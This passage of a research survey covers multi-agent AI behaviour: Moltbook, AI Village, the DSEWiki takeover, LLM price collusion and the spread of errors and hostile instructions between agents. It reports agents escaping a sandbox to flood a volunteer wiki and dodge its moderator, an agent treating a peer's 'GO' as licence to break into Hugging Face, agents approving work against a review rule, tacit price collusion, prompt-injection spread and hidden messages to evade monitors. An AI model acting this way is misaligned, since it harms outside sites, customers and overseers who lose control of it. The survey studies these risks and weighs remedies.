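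Li reports that when one agent commented on another's posts, the other reciprocated in about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also finds less mutual exchange among agents than on Reddit.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which agents readily followed a majority, because the two kinds of study measure different things. An agent in a naming game has one choice to make and a reason to match its partner. Li and colleagues looked for a lasting change in what an agent writes about, which its owner's instructions may largely determine. Their test would count an agent as uninfluenced if it copied the text in front of it and then forgot it. The comment test also included only accounts with at least 40 posts, and some of Moltbook's busiest accounts were probably scripts.

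### AI Village

AI Village is much smaller and better documented. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents, each with its own internet-connected computer, and a group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity. They chose Helen Keller International and had raised $300 after a week, according to AI Village's own blog. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it later grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents also have memory files, email and shared documents. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, they usually receive a new goal each Monday, and the newest models work in a separate room, which makes it possible to compare them with older ones.

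About a year into the Village, the agents' goal was to interact with agents outside it. They built what they called an embassy, a point of contact for outside agents, and held live conversations with more than 15 of them over A2A, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*. They also set up a presence on at least eight outside platforms, and learned that a network called Mycelnet had already been studying them. After they tried and failed to submit a comment on a government policy, an outside agent helped them submit it.

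Observers know which model each Village agent runs on and what goal it received, and can read its chats and memories. That is far more than anyone knows about an account on Moltbook. This information shows that the agents could find and work with strangers when told to, but not that they would have sought them out without being told to. Observers don't know who owns the outside agents or what instructions they received, because A2A does not reveal either.

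The agents' own explanations are also unreliable. In one week they struggled with what they thought were website faults, but most were their own mistakes in using the sites. This account comes from AI Digest's timeline, whose summaries are written by a language model and carry a warning about possible errors.

The project has also bothered people who never agreed to take part. In 2025 its agents sent the programmer Rob Pike unsolicited emails of thanks, which infuriated him. Willison (2026) argues that in such experiments a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

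### The takeover of a German wiki

In May and June 2026, agents run by OpenAI found each other without being told to, and this harmed a volunteer-run website. The agents were working through timed research questions. Each agent had to look up a number on a public statistics site, wait between 10 and 90 minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. An agent ran for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. Its sandbox was apparently supposed to let it read the internet but not write to it.

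DSEWiki, a little-used German site about 25 years old, accepted edits from inside the sandbox. Agents that had reached a later question posted their answers there for agents that had not. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the sequence:

- 24 May: agents start posting lists of links on DSEWiki.
- 2 June: a human moderator notices and cleans up.
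- 16 June: activity explodes, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies with names that begin with "ZZZ".
- 22 June: the edits stop, apart from one last burst on 1 and 2 July.

The agents did modest harm. They filled the site with thousands of pages, which the moderator had to delete while the agents worked around the deletions.

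Four independent researchers traced the edits and published their findings on 4 September. The wiki's operator helped them recover every edit from the server logs, including those to deleted pages. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Visits also came from addresses associated with OpenAI, and many agents had chosen usernames that mentioned the company. The cloud addresses and usernames alone would not have proved a link to OpenAI, since anyone can rent space on Azure or pick a username.

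A day later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, notes that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. The researchers had no access to the agents' private reasoning, so they could describe what the agents did but not determine why.

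The logs also showed what was on a page before each edit, which let De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, measure how much the agents copied. They found that an agent chose a page, a piece of a username or a wording with a probability close to its share of what was visible. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. For wording, the chance that an agent used form A rather than form B was

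P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

where ρ is the share of A already on the page, a is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the reverse. Both a and b reflect the model's own habits.

This is weaker than the majority-following in the laboratory, because copying in proportion does not enlarge a lead. But it preserves an early lead for a long time when habits are weak. For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, a and b added up to 0.09, so about 91% of an early bias would survive after new uses had replaced all the old ones on a page, and 39% would remain after ten such turnovers. For habits such as capitalisation, the sum was 0.28, and only 4% would remain after ten turnovers. Whoever writes first can therefore steer later agents without access to the model, most easily on new content such as procedures and supposed answers.

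OpenAI's agents also affected larger sites. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents from the same infrastructure broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits and tried to exploit a note-taking tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The attempts on the tool failed, and none of the edits were on pages that ordinary readers see. The foundation also said the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, a more tentative claim than the one about DSEWiki.

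### Observation and experiment

Observing live populations reveals behaviour that nobody thought to test. An experimenter decides in advance how agents can communicate, and would probably not have included an abandoned German wiki. Observation also covers the spammers, careless owners and security failures that laboratory groups lack, and it can continue for months. Of the 629 Moltbook accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, three-quarters posted nothing in the following days, which suggests that their owners had lost interest.

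Observation is much worse than experiment at establishing causes. Two agents may write alike because one copied the other, because they run on the same model or because they have the same owner, and it is rarely possible to tell which from Moltbook's public data. An experimenter can give identical agents different histories and compare the results. An experimenter can also repeat a run to see how much of the result was luck. In one naming game, all 40 groups settled on the same letter, so the choice was probably not luck. Moltbook has launched only once, so nobody can say whether a second launch would also have produced a religion.

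The wiki record came close to an experiment because it preserved what was visible before each edit, though not what the agent read. The operator of a live platform could go further and show different feeds to randomly chosen halves of the population, which would help show whether agents influence one another or are merely similar. On Moltbook, only Meta can run that test, because outside researchers can post questions, as Li and colleagues did, but can't change the feed.

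## Overuse of shared resources and collusion on prices

OpenAI's agents filled DSEWiki with pages and left a volunteer to clean up. Agents can similarly overuse any resource, such as a website's capacity or a data service with a usage limit, when part of the burden falls on others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions small code-hosting sites that went down when programs competed to download training data for language models from them.

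### Why each agent takes more

Willis and colleagues study overuse with a game in which agents harvest a common stock. Suppose four agents share 16 units for 20 rounds. In each round, a restrained agent takes an eighth of the stock and a greedy one takes a quarter. The remaining R units then regrow to

R + 2R(1 − R/16)

If all four agents are restrained, they take 8 units and the other 8 grow back to 16. If all four are greedy, they empty the stock in the first round and nothing regrows. The rules give these totals over the 20 rounds:

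| Agents that are greedy every round | Each greedy agent gets | Each restrained agent gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 160 |
| One | 46 | 23 | 115 |
| Two | 12 | 6 | 37 |
| All four | 4 | – | 16 |

A single greedy agent gains 6 units, and each of the others loses 17. In a group this small, the greedy agent also suffers from the damage, because its quarter soon comes from a much smaller stock. A larger group removes this limit on its gain. With 64 agents and a proportionally larger stock, one greedy agent collects about 79 units instead of 40, and each of the others loses less than one. But if a third or more of the agents are greedy in every round, the stock shrinks towards zero.

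### Populations of selfish and collective strategies

To simulate large groups with less computation, Willis and colleagues had models write strategies instead of playing every round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into programs. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The models wrote 9,216 programs for three games. In each round, a program received the number of agents that had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

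The common-resource game was one of the three. In the public-goods game, each agent can pay one unit into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among everyone. In the shared-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in a group of four, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves.

| Model and instructions | Public good | Shared risk | Common resource |
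|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini, collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT, collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

All three models followed the instructions but interpreted them differently. In the public-goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy cooperated only if all three other players had just done so, while Claude's and GPT's needed only about one cooperator. How readily a strategy cooperates doesn't predict well how a whole group will fare. Gemini's strategies preserved the common resource in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even an entirely collective Gemini population achieved only about half of the possible welfare. Collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size up to 256.

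In the last experiment, the mix of strategies could change. The 512 simulated users compared their results with others' and tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone doing better. The next table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible group result to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
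|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

This is partly because an agent that contributes one unit to the public pot gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also sometimes made up entirely of collective agents, and other users copy them when they succeed.

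The simulated users acted only on payoffs and could not talk, build a reputation or punish anyone, all of which help people manage common resources. The comparison between group sizes is more reliable than the exact percentages, which depend on how strongly users prefer to copy successful ones. An operator can also cap what each agent takes, a remedy the game leaves out.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

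In those games, more cooperation is usually better because nobody outside the group is affected. Rival sellers benefit together from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the others, much as a greedy agent is tempted to take a double share. If the sellers' agents all cooperate by keeping prices high, customers pay more.

Sellers collude tacitly when they hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The competitive price here is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price. A seller that stays above this price gives up the immediate profit from undercutting its rivals, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how the others would respond.

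Let πC be a seller's profit per round while everyone colludes, πD its profit in a round when it alone undercuts, and πN its profit when everyone competes. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Suppose the sellers keep prices high until someone undercuts, and then compete forever. A seller that never undercuts earns

πC + δπC + δ²πC + … = πC / (1 − δ)

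A seller that undercuts now earns πD once and πN in every later round:

πD + δπN / (1 − δ)

Colluding is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

If a seller earns 22 by undercutting, 15 by colluding and 10 by competing, the threshold for δ is 7/12, or about 0.58. At δ = 0.5, the seller undercuts because that yields a total of 32, compared with 30 from colluding. At δ = 0.9, it keeps its price high because colluding yields 150, compared with 112 from undercutting.

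Software that changes prices every day clears this threshold easily, since even a seller that discounts profits by 10% a year has a daily δ of 0.9997. Detection can be a bigger obstacle. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add the probability ρ that a rival notices the cut:

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN))

The threshold in the example rises to 0.74 if rivals notice half of all price cuts, and to 0.93 if they notice one in ten. The formula shows when high prices can last, but competing in every round is also stable, so it takes experiments to find out whether agents will arrive at high prices.

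### From trial and error to language models

Researchers often summarise the result of such an experiment with a collusion index:

(π − πN) / (πM − πN)

π is the average profit that the sellers earned, and πM is what each would earn if one monopolist set all the prices. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If 15 is the monopoly profit in the example above, an average profit of 12 gives an index of 0.4.

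Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made this a serious topic before language models could set prices. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores a value for every price it could charge after every combination of recent prices. After each round it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next round)

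The pricing programs knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. Across 1,000 sessions per experiment, they typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial. The main limitation was that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

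Language models can collude on prices without being trained on the pricing task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see both sellers' recent prices and its own sales, and left notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with its rival.

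Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. Agents warned against actions that "undermine profitability" earned close to monopoly profits. The index was still about 0.55 for agents told that a lower price usually sells more. A merchant could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

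Reasoning about price wars contributed to the high prices. When the researchers rewound a session and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. They also tried to make agents less patient by telling them to prefer earlier profits, but the agents charged as much as before and their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The effect also appeared in auctions, where bidders reminded that low bids are more profitable kept 11.5% of an item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for bidders reminded that high bids win.

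In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits. The index was about 0.43. The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 had, but its pricing was still far from competitive.

### What makes high prices fragile

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are an easy case for collusion. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" agents to maximise profit in the current round.

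| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | $1.51–1.58 | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
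| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences between agents in patience, data and type of algorithm all lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

The figures for three or more sellers understate overpricing because they use the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, as the benchmark. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. The study's demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. Adding sellers reduced overpricing but did not eliminate it, even with five.

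Collusion looks less fragile with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. In five runs per combination, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Pairs that differed in patience or data still charged 36% and 42% above it, more than any pair of DeepSeek agents. However, the patient pair's average price of $2.31 was well above the monopoly price of $1.92. If both sellers charged $2.31, they would lose so many customers that their collusion index would be only about 0.14. Such high prices still hurt customers, but they look more like bad pricing than successful collusion.

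### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing cheating. An index can't detect these rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for them by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63. If the rival also drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full. Even without collusion, a seller that only maximises its current profit matches 29% to 44% of a cut.

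Q-learning programs passed this test for genuine collusion. Their profit index was 0.86, they responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money. Of the nine prompted language models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them almost in full, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

Several of the others kept prices high for reasons unrelated to their rivals. One small model, Qwen3-8B, set a markup over the competitive price that was nearly twice the monopoly markup. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, its markup fell to almost exactly the monopoly level. This multiplication amounts to a change of currency unit, which should make no difference to a seller that understands its market.

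Training can produce pricing agents that behave alike until a rival undercuts them. Tran and Yu trained one copy of a very small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. When each type was paired with itself, both reached a profit index of 0.96. The agents trained against the copying rival never punished a price cut. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched price cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

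The distinction matters because a remedy aimed at punishment cannot lower a fixed markup. High prices harm customers even when punishment doesn't sustain them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that tests for punishment can miss these prices. It also notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful, because breaking competition law requires an agreement. Customers may therefore have no legal remedy, whether or not punishment keeps prices high.

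### Would it survive outside the laboratory?

Much of the scepticism concerns Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews studies in which collusion broke down once the programs experimented enough with new prices, or when they moved to a market they had not trained in. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning. The programs may also need a million rounds to learn, which would take many decades if prices changed once an hour.

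These objections apply less to newer methods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports more advanced algorithms that learned collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, language models reached high prices within 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one price change an hour.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Bichler and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change at stations with no local rival. If the software had simply judged demand better, those stations would probably have raised prices too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. However, these programs were not language-model agents, and the study does not show what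 strategy they had learned.

Language models have begun to set real prices. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found that most evidence on collusion still comes from simulated markets and that few studies observe agents trading with each other in live markets.

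Real markets have more sellers than the laboratory, different software and shifting demand, all of which make coordination harder. But they may also let agents communicate, and the same survey describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. The laboratory results are therefore most relevant to markets where two or three sellers watch each other's prices closely, such as neighbouring petrol stations or airlines on the same route, and much less relevant to a marketplace with hundreds of sellers.

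### Which human remedies transfer

Governments have fought human cartels for more than a century. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups their methods into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and proposes a version of each for AI agents. Several of these methods raise the threshold for δ. The table uses the earlier example, with profits of 22, 15 and 10.

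| Remedy | Effect in the example | Lowest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 |
| Market design that hides half of all price cuts from rivals | Punishment becomes less likely | 0.74 |
| A fine of 30 with a 10% chance of detection each round | Colluding earns 12 instead of 15 | 0.83 |
| Leniency that guarantees the first seller to undercut 15 a round afterwards | Punishment no longer hurts | None below 1 |

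**Sanctions.** An operator can lower an agent's score, take away some of its tools or bar it from the marketplace. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a financial penalty based on expected damages, which brought the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt helped less. But in Keppo and colleagues' tests, an instruction to avoid collusion brought the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini agents almost down to cost. A regulator can't rely on such prompts, since firms have little reason to write them and outsiders may not be able to check whether they have.

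Sanctions also require knowing whom to punish. Idowu and colleagues note that it can be hard to trace a joint outcome to a particular agent, and that a developer can slightly alter a barred agent and relaunch it as a new one. Fining the company behind the agent avoids the second problem, provided someone can link the two.

Penalties may also come too late. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's programming work. A rule barred them from approving work without the complete log, but the log was too long to fit within the message limit. Since the work was usually sound and correct verdicts earned points, the agents learned to approve it anyway. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that stage and continued it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept breaking the rule.

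| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lifting the message limit solved the problem immediately. The agents then read the logs and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. Their earlier behavior differed considerably from a cartel's, because they were getting around a rule that they could not follow while still doing the job. Cahyono also tried a pricing game, but it gave no usable result. The experiment does show that removing the reward for a habit may not end it while the agents still remember it.

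**Leniency.** Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing agents, in which a regulator promises to cover the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. If the promise is credible, every seller has an incentive to cut first, and the regulator never has to pay.

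The scheme works only if there is a threat of punishment that it can neutralise. An agent that charges a fixed markup and ignores its rivals is not influenced by such a threat and has no conspiracy to report. Agents might also file false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward.

Investigators of collusion among AI agents have an advantage over those who pursue human cartels, because they can keep a complete record of what the agents do and rerun a market with one decision changed, as Tran and Yu did. The agents' written reasoning is less reliable evidence. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model wrote openly about its cooperative aims, but its reasoning did not accurately reflect how it set prices. The model with the most accurate reasoning still charged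 more than the competitive price. Agents can also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, so reading their conversations may not be enough.

Statistical screens can check many markets for suspicious patterns, but they require a benchmark for competitive prices. Researchers can calculate this benchmark in a simulation, though it may be unknown in a new market. Agents that run on the same model may also choose similar prices without responding to each other, just as they make similar mistakes.

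**Market design.** Operators can make collusion harder by keeping bids secret, delaying information about rivals' prices or making it easier for new sellers to join. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, which had helped them signal to each other. Keppo and colleagues' results support limiting the data that competitors share and increasing the variety of algorithms they use. Garra found that adding a seller with random prices worked better than either the warning or the penalty, although in a real market somebody would have to cover that seller's losses.

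Price secrecy also hinders buyers and their agents, who need to compare prices. It relies on a marketplace operator whose interests may differ from the buyers'. In the demand model that Fish and Keppo used, raising both sellers' prices from $1.47 to $1.70 increases total revenue by about 6%, so a marketplace that charges a percentage of sales would gain from moderate collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

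**Governance.** Companies can separate the people who tune an agent for profit from those who check it for collusion, and give the checkers the power to shut it down. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating agents, as some authorities rotate inspectors to stop them getting too close to an industry. Cahyono's results suggest rotation has to be thorough. When a new agent replaced one of a pair and the rewards continued, the new pair was usually breaking the rule together within five rounds, even if the new agent ran on a different model.

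An agent needs to be tested even if it says it has no intention of colluding. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not. A useful test has to include rivals that undercut the agent's price as well as rivals that cooperate, because an agent that would punish a price cut can behave just like one that wouldn't until a rival cuts its price.

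## How errors and hostile instructions spread between agents

Contagion is the spread of an error or hostile instruction from agent to agent. Sellers' agents that keep prices high all profit from doing so, but contagion can happen without such an incentive, and the agents that pass it on may be working against their own principals. Reid and colleagues describe three routes: messages between agents, tools or data that many agents share, and public signals such as prices and ratings.

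### Messages, shared tools and public signals

Agents tend to treat a message from another agent as a legitimate request, because training rarely teaches models to question whoever instructs them. An agent that reads a hostile instruction may obey it and repeat it in its own messages, so each recipient can become a new source. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. The count includes attempts whether or not any agent obeyed them.

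A message from another agent can persuade an agent to do something it had already decided against. One example comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI models carried out after escaping from a cybersecurity test. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) summarises what OpenAI and the evaluation group METR reported about the break-in. The agents communicated by writing files to a package manager, which is a system for distributing software. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure outside the test. Another then posted "GO" with a made-up six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

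A shared file can make an error look like a fact. In AI Village in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. They ran on models from different companies, so a mix of models did not stop the error from spreading.

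Tampering with a popular tool can mislead agents on a larger scale. Reid and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found that altered tool descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents.

Agents that react to public signals, such as prices, can amplify a problem without anyone deceiving them. Suppose that every 1% fall in a price leads agents to sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. An initial fall of 1% then becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2% in total. If each 1% leads to another 0.8%, the total is 5%, and if it leads to another 1% or more, the fall doesn't stop by itself. This route has the least evidence behind it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, raises the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money at once, but calls such structural risks mostly theoretical so far.

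### When an outbreak grows

The reproduction number R, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise:

R = contacts per hour × chance of transmission × hours before detection

Suppose a compromised agent contacts 20 others an hour, each contact has a 2% chance of compromising the recipient, and someone isolates the agent after five hours. The agent then compromises an average of R = 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2 others, which lead to four more, then eight. If isolation takes only two hours, R is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. R stays below 1 as long as isolation takes less than two and a half hours.

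These numbers are invented, and the formula makes several assumptions:

- Every contact is with a different agent that is not yet compromised, which is roughly true only early on in a large population.
- All agents have the same number of contacts and are equally easy to compromise.
- One agent's resistance says nothing about another's.
- A compromised agent starts transmitting at once and stops for good when someone detects it.

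Unequal contacts can make an outbreak much worse. Suppose nine in ten agents have 10 contacts an hour and the rest have 110, so the average is still 20. If a busy agent is also 11 times as likely to be on the receiving end, the calculation has to weight each agent by its contacts:

(0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 110²) / 20 = 65

With detection after two hours, R is now 2.6 rather than 0.8.

In a monoculture, an average can also be misleading. A 2% chance of transmission might mean that one hostile message in 50 works on every agent and the others work on none. Most outbreaks would then fail immediately, but a message that worked would have an R of 100 if detection took five hours.

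Shared tools do not fit the formula well, because a single tampered tool can compromise many agents before any of them passes anything on. An outbreak that starts this way will end if R is below 1, but it can still be large. If 3,000 agents an hour call the tool, 2% of them follow its hidden instruction, and the operator removes the tool after two hours, the first wave is 120 agents. With an R of 0.8, the average total is 600.

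### How errors grow in teams of agents

Errors also spread without an attacker when one agent hands faulty work to the next. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification. Adding a verification step raised the success rate by 15.6%. The taxonomy shows how often each type of failure occurs, but not how far errors spread between agents.

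Later agents often don't correct earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

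In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organising a team of agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software repair, and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised teams, one agent coordinated the others and checked their work. Peer-to-peer agents debated in rounds, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some contact between peers.

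| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Average task failure rate | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 58% |
| Peer-to-peer | 7.8 | 52.3% | 263% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 285% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 515% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already failed more than half of them. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and the other teams failed at about the single agent's rate. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification did not by itself significantly predict success.

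Checking caught some types of error. Agents in centralised teams omitted necessary context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. But the type of task affected performance more than how the team was organised. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

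*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models why a central checker should help. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job and make an error with probability p, and the job fails if any error survives. If the checker catches a share d of errors, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With ten agents that each have a 5% error rate, the job fails 40% of the time without a checker and 12% of the time with one that catches three-quarters of errors. The calculation treats errors as independent and equally likely to be caught. The second assumption may be wrong if the checker runs on the same model as the workers, because it may miss the errors they tend to make.

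The paper that proposes the model cites the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 as evidence, but this evidence is poor. In the model, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The main experiments by Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so the model allows at most a fourfold increase in failures, and the 17.2 must measure something else.

### One persuasive voice

Agents that debate can correct each other, but one agent can also mislead the rest. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three copies of a model discuss multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then vote. When they told one copy to argue for a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%. Adding agents or rounds did little to help.

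Part of that fall occurs because one of the three votes is now always wrong. The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the subject, and agreed more and more with the saboteur. GPT-4o largely resisted. Its accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and its agreement with the saboteur fell. A single headline range therefore hides large differences in susceptibility between models.

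A confident argument can sway an agent more than an accurate one, even when the agent's only job is to judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) cites an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another argued emotionally for a false one. The model judging them often chose the false answer, and with high confidence.

Social deduction games test whether agents can spot a deceiver among their peers. Reid and colleagues report that agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games in WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf. They note that the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. The win rate could reflect good lying, poor detection or both, because the same kind of model plays both sides.

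Robinson and colleagues measured the effects of helpful and harmful advice separately in six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agents either helpful or harmful advice. On average, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with harmful advice.

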